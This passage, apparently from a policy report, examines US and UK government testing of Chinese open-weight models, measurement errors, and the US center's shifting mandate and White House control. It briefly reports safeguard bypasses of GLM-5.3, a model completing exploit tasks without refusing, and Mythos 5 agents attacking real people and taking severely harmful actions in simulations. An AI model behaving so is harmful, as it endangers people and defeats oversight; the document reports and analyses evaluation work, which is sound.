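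The method changed most with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April 2026. The center chose its whole set of tests before it had results, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. Two of the tests were non-public. It then combined the scores with item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that a model solves a task is

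*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. The center reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. For a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the published scores imply the following:

| Model | Ability score | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
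| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

The center's cost comparison favored DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after the center excluded those that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged much more per token. In 2025 the center had reported that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones.

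CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more cautious still. It covers a model that the Beijing company released on June 16 and lists the developer's claims next to the center's own results. The center judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. In a summary published on July 17, CAISI (2026) called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". None of the public hijacking attacks in the center's collection worked on the model, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building software exploits. The center added that anyone who runs the weights can get around the refusals, so its results show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts.

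The center and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to be published. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

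The delay does not seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some suspicion. The US center published its own assessment on September 17 and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

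### How many months behind?

The UK institute's work is a useful comparison, because its founding mission, to minimize surprise from advances in AI, named no rival state. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the July 2026 study that put the lag at four to seven months. It covers two of the models that the Americans had assessed:

| Model | Tests | Similar closed model | Gap |
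|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK cyber puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK cyber puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
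| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the American measurements are sound, because the UK institute and the US center used different tests and both concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The UK institute used 70 of its private puzzles, with five attempts at each, while the US center relied mainly on a public exploit test and a set of 285 hacking challenges. The two bodies are allies that share software and sometimes work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated bodies would be.

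The eight-month figure for V4 Pro does not contradict the British five months, because the American figure also covers software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Even within that set, the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro came within about three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

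V4 Pro had similar trouble on a test the center didn't create. On the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. This makes it less likely that the center, which created PortBench itself, built that test for Chinese models to fail. The center's hacking result for V4 Pro is less solid, because the center tested the model on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

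The estimated gap also depends on the choice of reference model. A tester calculates the gap by finding an older closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. Closed models appear at irregular intervals, so an open model that scores between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could be matched with either, which changes the estimate by about three months. The UK study's range also leaves out its worst result. V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated company network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then.

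A month does not always represent the same amount of progress, even on the same tests. On the American scale, the best closed models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and 261 in the next two months, up to GPT-5.5. A 100-point deficit would have equaled about three months of progress at the first pace and less than one at the second. If leading models suddenly improve, an open model can be a few months behind and still far less capable. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% on the exploit test, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

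The UK institute said its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The index combines different tests, so this result doesn't show that the gap widened after GLM-5.2.

Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out differences in price. The UK institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus, although extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

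The joint assessment of Kimi K3 avoided giving a gap in months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported these results:

| Test | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step simulated attack | Step 28.5 | Step 17 | Step 11 |
| Exploit test, share of points | Not given | 32% | 24% |
| Exploit tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 | Not given |

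Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from the exploit test alone. They called the assessment preliminary. Its language is neutral and does not mention adversaries, which may be due to the British partner or to the center's own change of tone.

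### Errors in measurement

Japan's AI Safety Institute caught a large measurement error in October 2026, when it gave GLM-5.3 the same exploit test, ExploitBench. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how close it gets to a working attack.

GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found from the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that control how the test software handles a model's reasoning and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, above Claude Opus 4.8's 5.22. The institute could not tell which setting had made the difference.

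A tester who hoped to find a weak Chinese model might have accepted the first score. Several organizations have now run ExploitBench on the two Z.ai models, so outsiders can compare their results as shares of the available points:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, new settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| US center | 21.4% | About 61% |
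| UK and US institutes jointly | 24% | Not tested |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |

The American figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because the center counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute gave the model one attempt. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model, describes pooling what the model achieved over three "revisions" of each task. Both organizations could have reasons to prefer a high score, Z.ai to advertise the model and the center to warn about it, but the Japanese result suggests that neither exaggerated much.

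Running downloaded weights makes such errors more likely, because the tester has to set up everything that the developer normally handles. To reduce this risk with GLM-5.2, the US center used the recommended settings and the compressed version of the model that Z.ai itself seems to offer customers. It also used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two question-and-answer tests. This last check would reveal a configuration problem, but it is less reassuring about agent tasks. Japan's institute had problems when the model had to call a tool many times in a row, which a question-and-answer test does not require.

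A company that hosts its own model can add filters that the weights alone don't include. The center warned that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results from its tests of the weights, especially on security. Its figures apply to a bank that wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, or to anyone worried about criminals doing so, but they are a poor guide for customers of Z.ai's service. Testing the weights also keeps the center's private questions off a Chinese company's computers.

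### Choices about what to measure

An accurate number can still mislead if the tester chose the wrong comparison, and the 2025 cost finding is the clearest case. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, objected that the center had compared the prices of the companies' online services, although DeepSeek's users can also run the model themselves. It added that DeepSeek had just released newer models that cost more than 50% less for the same performance.

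If a job cost $100 on V3.1, it would have cost $65 on GPT-5 mini and $50 on a newer DeepSeek model at half V3.1's price, which would reverse the center's ranking. In the center's defense, an evaluation takes time and can't include every model released just before publication, and self-hosting still requires paying for computers. The center gave a better reply in May 2026, when it stated its rule for choosing the American model and published a result that mostly favored DeepSeek.

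For its tests of ability, the center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But criminals usually face those filters when they use a closed model, whereas they can download GLM-5.2 without any. A Chinese model several months behind in ability might therefore be more useful to them than a better American one, and a headline about America's lead could falsely reassure defenders.

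The political tests look only for one government's narratives, so they can find only one kind of bias and can't show whether American models are politically neutral. Still, buyers have good reason to ask whether a Chinese model censors its answers, and the tests can produce favorable results, as they did for Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish and Arabic. The center left these tests out of its published results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which made those reports more like the UK institute's work.

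The national aim is clearest in the center's choice of which models to report on publicly. NIST's list of the center's releases includes no comparable report on an American model since the joint evaluation of o1 in December 2024. American models appear in the series as reference points, usually with better scores. The center has published how often GLM-5.2 refused to build exploits, but most of what it finds under its agreements with American companies stays confidential.

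There is a reasonable case for treating open-weight models differently. A developer can't repair or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so users need to know its weaknesses. That justifies publishing the Chinese results, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing about American models already on sale. The format of the GLM-5.2 report would suit assessments of those models.

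## Who the institute answers to: the US center and the White House

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US center. The center originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk, and President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. The center survived as part of NIST, but because no statute fixed its duties or how its director is chosen, the administration was able to change both on its own.

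### The mandate, old and new

MeriTalk describes the original mission as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced that mission in June 2025 and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the renamed center would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main contact in government.

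| Function | What the institute did until early 2025 | Mandate of June 2025 | Change by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Drafted guidelines | Write guidelines on the security of AI; help industry develop voluntary standards | "NIST staff" replaces the name of one NIST laboratory |
| American models | Tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI to advance the science of AI safety | Make voluntary agreements; lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" to national security | "SI" replaces "AI" |
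| Foreign models | Published no assessments | Compare US and "adversary" systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | "SI" replaces "AI" |
| Other agencies | Formed the TRAINS Taskforce | Develop tests with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office | None |
| Work abroad | Brought allied institutes together for their network's first meeting | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure US dominance of standards | "NIST staff" again; "SI" replaces "AI" |

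The June 2025 list does not mention safety. It added competition with other countries and made the center an advocate for American companies abroad. NIST has hardly changed the official wording since, so it leaves out nearly everything that happened to the center in 2026.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. The White House removed Burns after four days, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy news site Transformer. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

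The department then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later asked in a letter why the White House had "ousted" both directors. There is no good evidence that Fall was ousted, and elsewhere in the letter Khanna (2026) wrote that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since Fall left, so the center has no full-time head.

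The center didn't have much influence even while Fall was in charge. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. The center had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had briefings on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president and had little to do with the center's evaluations. Developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable also suggest that the center had limited influence. They list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center.

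### Executive Order 14409

Other agencies were already interested in the center's work. In late April, the office of the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the testing of AI models for hacking ability to the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. The order doesn't name the center, but it requires these agencies to consult the director of NIST, among others.

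The process for a new model is supposed to work like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests and compare the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
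4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might be banks or power companies that need time to secure their systems.

A developer can refuse at any stage, because participation is voluntary and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms. The 30 days also come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public launch.

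The order is least clear about who decides. It has the agencies develop the tests and determine the threshold, then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as also covering the verdict on each model. If that is right, the NSA director decides both how good at hacking a model must be to count and whether a particular model is that good. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, understood the order to let the director also decide when to share the assessments with developers.

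Liu objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. Japan's institute made a large one in its first test of GLM-5.3, but it published both its scores, and other testers had run the same benchmark. If the NSA made the same error in a classified test, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and skip the early review, and hardly anyone could notice.

There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, and the NSA knows more about real cyber operations than a civilian laboratory does. But neither fact requires the same official to set the threshold and apply it.

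The NSA also has an interest in these models as a user. On June 5, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. An agency that wants a model for its own work may judge it differently from one that only tests it. The Service also points out that the order provides no new money and doesn't define a covered model, and that collecting sensitive details about unreleased models in government systems would make those systems a target.

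The agencies had until August 1 to set all this up. On August 3, a group of Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration what its policy was on limiting access to advanced models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). The letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. None of them runs the NSA or the center, which suggests how hard it had become to tell who was responsible.

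### What the center stopped publishing, and when

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

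This can't be literally true, because NIST lists several publications from after June. The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the center's output is divided by type:

| Type of output | Last one before June 9, 2026 | Published since then |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for American models | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None |
| Test results for Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 1 | GLM-5.2 on July 17, Kimi K3 on July 23, GLM-5.3 on September 17 |
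| Tests of Chinese models for propaganda | Kimi K2 Thinking | None for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| Guidance on methods and security | NIST AI 800-4, early 2026 | Incident practices on October 16, draft on uplift in November |

The pause on Chinese models was short. The center published nothing about them for 11 weeks, from May 1 to July 17, and some of that gap is normal because Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.2 until June 16 and testing takes time. The July report came out before the August 1 deadline in the order, so officials either lifted the pause early or made an exception for Chinese models, but no public document shows which.

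Reports devoted to American models had stopped about a year and a half before the June order. The order therefore removed little information that the public had been getting about American companies, although it may have stopped reports that the center was planning.

In an August letter, Khanna complained that the center no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Khanna knew that other results were still coming out, because the letter quotes the July assessment of Kimi K3. The complaint is accurate, but the propaganda results were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report on May 1, a month before the order. The AI Action Plan only required the center to publish such results "as appropriate", which gave it wide discretion to omit them.

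Guidance continued throughout, but security agencies have become more prominent here too. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes CISA and the NSA as leading the October project, although the document by NIST, NSA and CISA lists the center first among its authors. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announces another November publication, a report on a workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. That report came from NIST's cybersecurity program and shouldn't be counted as the center's work.

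The Associated Press was therefore right about the results that matter most for judging American companies, but wrong about research in general. The center's website may have added to the confusion. In late November, its main page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under news and updates. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed a section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to Transformer.

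Congress began asking questions before August, the date given in the Associated Press story. On June 26, Budd (2026) wrote to the White House, asking it to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Because Budd was a Republican who supported the administration's security aims, the letter was harder to dismiss as partisan than the later Democratic ones.

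### What is left for the civilian center

The executive order covers only hacking, but the center's mandate also includes biological and chemical weapons. No other agency has publicly taken over its unclassified tests in those areas. The center still assesses Chinese models, writes guidance and manages the voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements allow classified testing, so its staff could contribute to the NSA's work if the NSA invited them. In July, Transformer relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on. Two people familiar with the center's work said that it was testing frontier models as before.

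The US center does all this with very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call (2026), which is no more than it had in 2024. The Associated Press reports that this is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer reports that the UK budget is almost six times the American one, but its American figure includes a government loan, which brings the total to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

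The low budget limits the center's independence as well as its output. A small team that can't afford enough computing power or specialists has to borrow them from agencies with their own priorities, or ask companies for help.

The center got its third name in autumn. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and by mid-October the center was signing its guidance as CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new mandate, this one changed little besides the name.

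### The request to report to the White House

The Associated Press story of November 8 relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story doesn't identify the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. The headline says that staff already report there, which is more than the evidence establishes. Accounts from two former officials who know about "ongoing conversations" are good evidence that someone made the request, but weaker evidence of what has happened since.

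In one sense the request changes little, because the center already answers to the president through NIST and the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. The mandate also already directs the center to work with the White House science office on how to test models. But a formal chain of command creates records, so members of Congress know whom to question if the commerce secretary delays a report. If a White House aide asks for the delay in a phone call, they may never find out that the report existed.

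Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. The reported pause in June and the removed web page are evidence of muting, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. The White House could also use a center under its control against a company as easily as for one, and it has treated Anthropic harshly.

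Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and recent events reasonably support this view. People around the president made the decisions about Mythos and Fable, and the center was too far from that circle to affect them. The UK institute has had close ties to the prime minister, and Transformer considers it more influential across government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

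The British comparison is only partly useful. The UK institute kept publishing results that embarrassed developers while its staff advised the prime minister, but the American center published less about American models than the UK institute did, even before anyone asked it to report to the White House. More access to the president would be worth having if the center could also publish on its own schedule. Otherwise, the public would have to trust that its advice matched its findings.

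### Outside assessors and pending bills

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists addresses the NSA's double role by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to check the evaluation standards. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

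This would probably catch technical errors like the Japanese one, though it would take some time. It would protect less against political pressure, because the laboratories Liu names already work closely with the agencies whose tests they would review, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them, also oversees the NSA. A laboratory that answers to the Energy Department would be more independent.

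Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which seems overdue. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a utility, and without written criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether the reason was its security or its politics.

For the center itself, the main proposals are in two bills associated with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican:

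| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Progress by July 2026 | Approved in committee | Discussion draft |
| Legal status of the center | Written into law, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Written into law |
| Authorized funding | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million |
| Place in government | Study of moving it out of NIST | Out of NIST, but still in the Commerce Department |
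| Powers | Study of whether it needs more | Licenses and oversees private auditors of large AI developers |

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support more than $20 million, and Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. But a House rule kept lawmakers from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would also only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Even the full $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

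The Great American AI Act is more ambitious. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on the risks of their models and hire a licensed auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats objected that the draft's provision to override state laws was too broad, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

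Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, and the stability might help it recruit. But that would not by itself have prevented much of what happened in 2026. Unless the law said otherwise, the administration could still remove a director after four days or hold back a report. A more useful provision would require the center to publish its results for any model already on sale within, say, 90 days, or tell the science committees in Congress why it hadn't. The center could withhold classified details. Under this rule, members of Congress, who learned of the June pause from a newspaper, would have heard about it from the center.

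Moving the center to another department is less promising, because every cabinet secretary answers to the president and the center would be no further from the White House. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in American products. That conflict is real, and the Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move to the Defense Department, though, would put the center under the same secretary as the NSA, and the country would lose its one civilian check on the NSA's results.

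## Access without legal power: the White House request to withhold models from UK testers

In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them. AISI had no legal right to the models, and Anthropic had already released one without letting AISI test it first. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request.

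### The summer before

The US government had been taking more control over who could use the strongest American models. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of their launch. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI still restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

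In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was also deciding who could use the companies' special hacking models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official disputed this, telling reporters that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

On August 4, companies went to Washington to review the government's draft procedure for vetting models before release. The procedure was voluntary, and the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part, according to Fortune (2026). It covered only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). AISI most needs developers' cooperation for these models, because it can download open-weight ones itself.

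### Who confirmed what

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI. Politico cited a senior US administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

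A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic gave Politico no comment, OpenAI gave Bloomberg none, and the White House answered neither outlet. There is little doubt that the White House made the request, since officials of both governments confirmed it. It is less certain how far each company complied.

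There is less evidence for the reversal. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But on October 23 AISI published experiments on Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users, so AISI had evidently gained access by then.

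Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing on September 1, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

### Which models AISI missed

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
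| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes | Anthropic's announcement |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Apparently | A news report that AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Probably not | Press reports; Anthropic names other testers |
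| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly not | Press reports only |

The first two rows come from Quartz (2026) and from Anthropic, whose system card for Opus 5 includes AISI's tests on simulated networks. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among its outside evaluators, but not AISI. The list may be incomplete, so the omission doesn't prove that AISI did not test the model. Kelly said Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

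Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass testing by AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that the model was available only to US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to US organizations (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

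In the meantime, the White House had drawn up its vetting procedure, and AISI had disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had attacked real people during its tests. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after that incident, so it may have had its own reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1. The September 24 report makes American pressure the more likely explanation, but both could be true.

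### What a missed test costs

AISI could buy access to Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna once they were on sale, like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to test them while developers could still change their safeguards before public release. According to Ticong, Anthropic had earlier given government testers systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information, and had changed its defenses in response to what they found.

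These models were also significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, but three weeks later it put Opus 5.5 on general sale with safeguards.

METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 was valuable but did not replace testing by AISI. METR (2026) had access through a programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not set out to test the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. AISI would have asked different questions, such as how far the model could get through a simulated company network.

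A developer and an outside tester can get very different results when they study the same general question. Ticong reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. In AISI's October experiments, the rate of attempted attacks fell much further between the two models, almost to zero. The scenarios differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a developer would still want to understand a difference of that size before launch.

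AISI lost less in September than it might have, because its highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold after the July incident. A year earlier, the request would have interrupted a full testing program.

### The American reasons and the British reply

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. This is a serious argument. A model that is good at finding security flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and defenders need time to fix those flaws. Each additional tester also adds a place from which someone could steal the model or its findings, and AISI often works with versions that have fewer safeguards. The July incident was a fair reason to ask how securely AISI was handling such models, whether or not it influenced the White House.

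The official also said, "Because they're American companies", which concerns ownership more than security. The official said US review was the policy for "every new frontier model", yet AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 before their release that same summer. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or US reviewers had finished with those models early enough to leave AISI some time.

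The time AISI has before launch matters more than the order of testing. If a model is ready 20 working days before launch and the American review takes five, AISI has 15 left, which is more than METR had for Opus 5.5. If the review takes 18, AISI has two, and a rule that only requires the Americans to go first would in practice exclude the British. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as their institutes did in 2024.

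Allied countries also have systems to protect. Jones recalls that an earlier Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who worried about attacks on the global financial system. British banks use much of the same software as American ones, but the delay means their defenders start work later than American defenders.

The British government said little in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", while people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times of concern inside the government and the institute. A government that wants access back has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the White House, and the reversal came within weeks. But because the government stayed quiet, the British public had no official account of which models AISI had missed.

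### Would a British law have helped?

AISI's access depended on the companies' goodwill, and the episode revealed a further weakness, since goodwill toward AISI can give way to a request from a more powerful government. Britain could respond with a law that compels access, with a standing agreement with the United States, or by having AISI do more work that needs no early access. They protect against different problems:

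| Remedy | A company refuses access | The White House asks for a delay | The US government forbids sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British law | Strong protection | Gives the company a reason to say no | Little protection |
| Agreement with the US | No protection | Strong protection while both sides keep to it | Some protection |
| Work without early access | AISI stays useful but misses flaws before launch | The same | The same |

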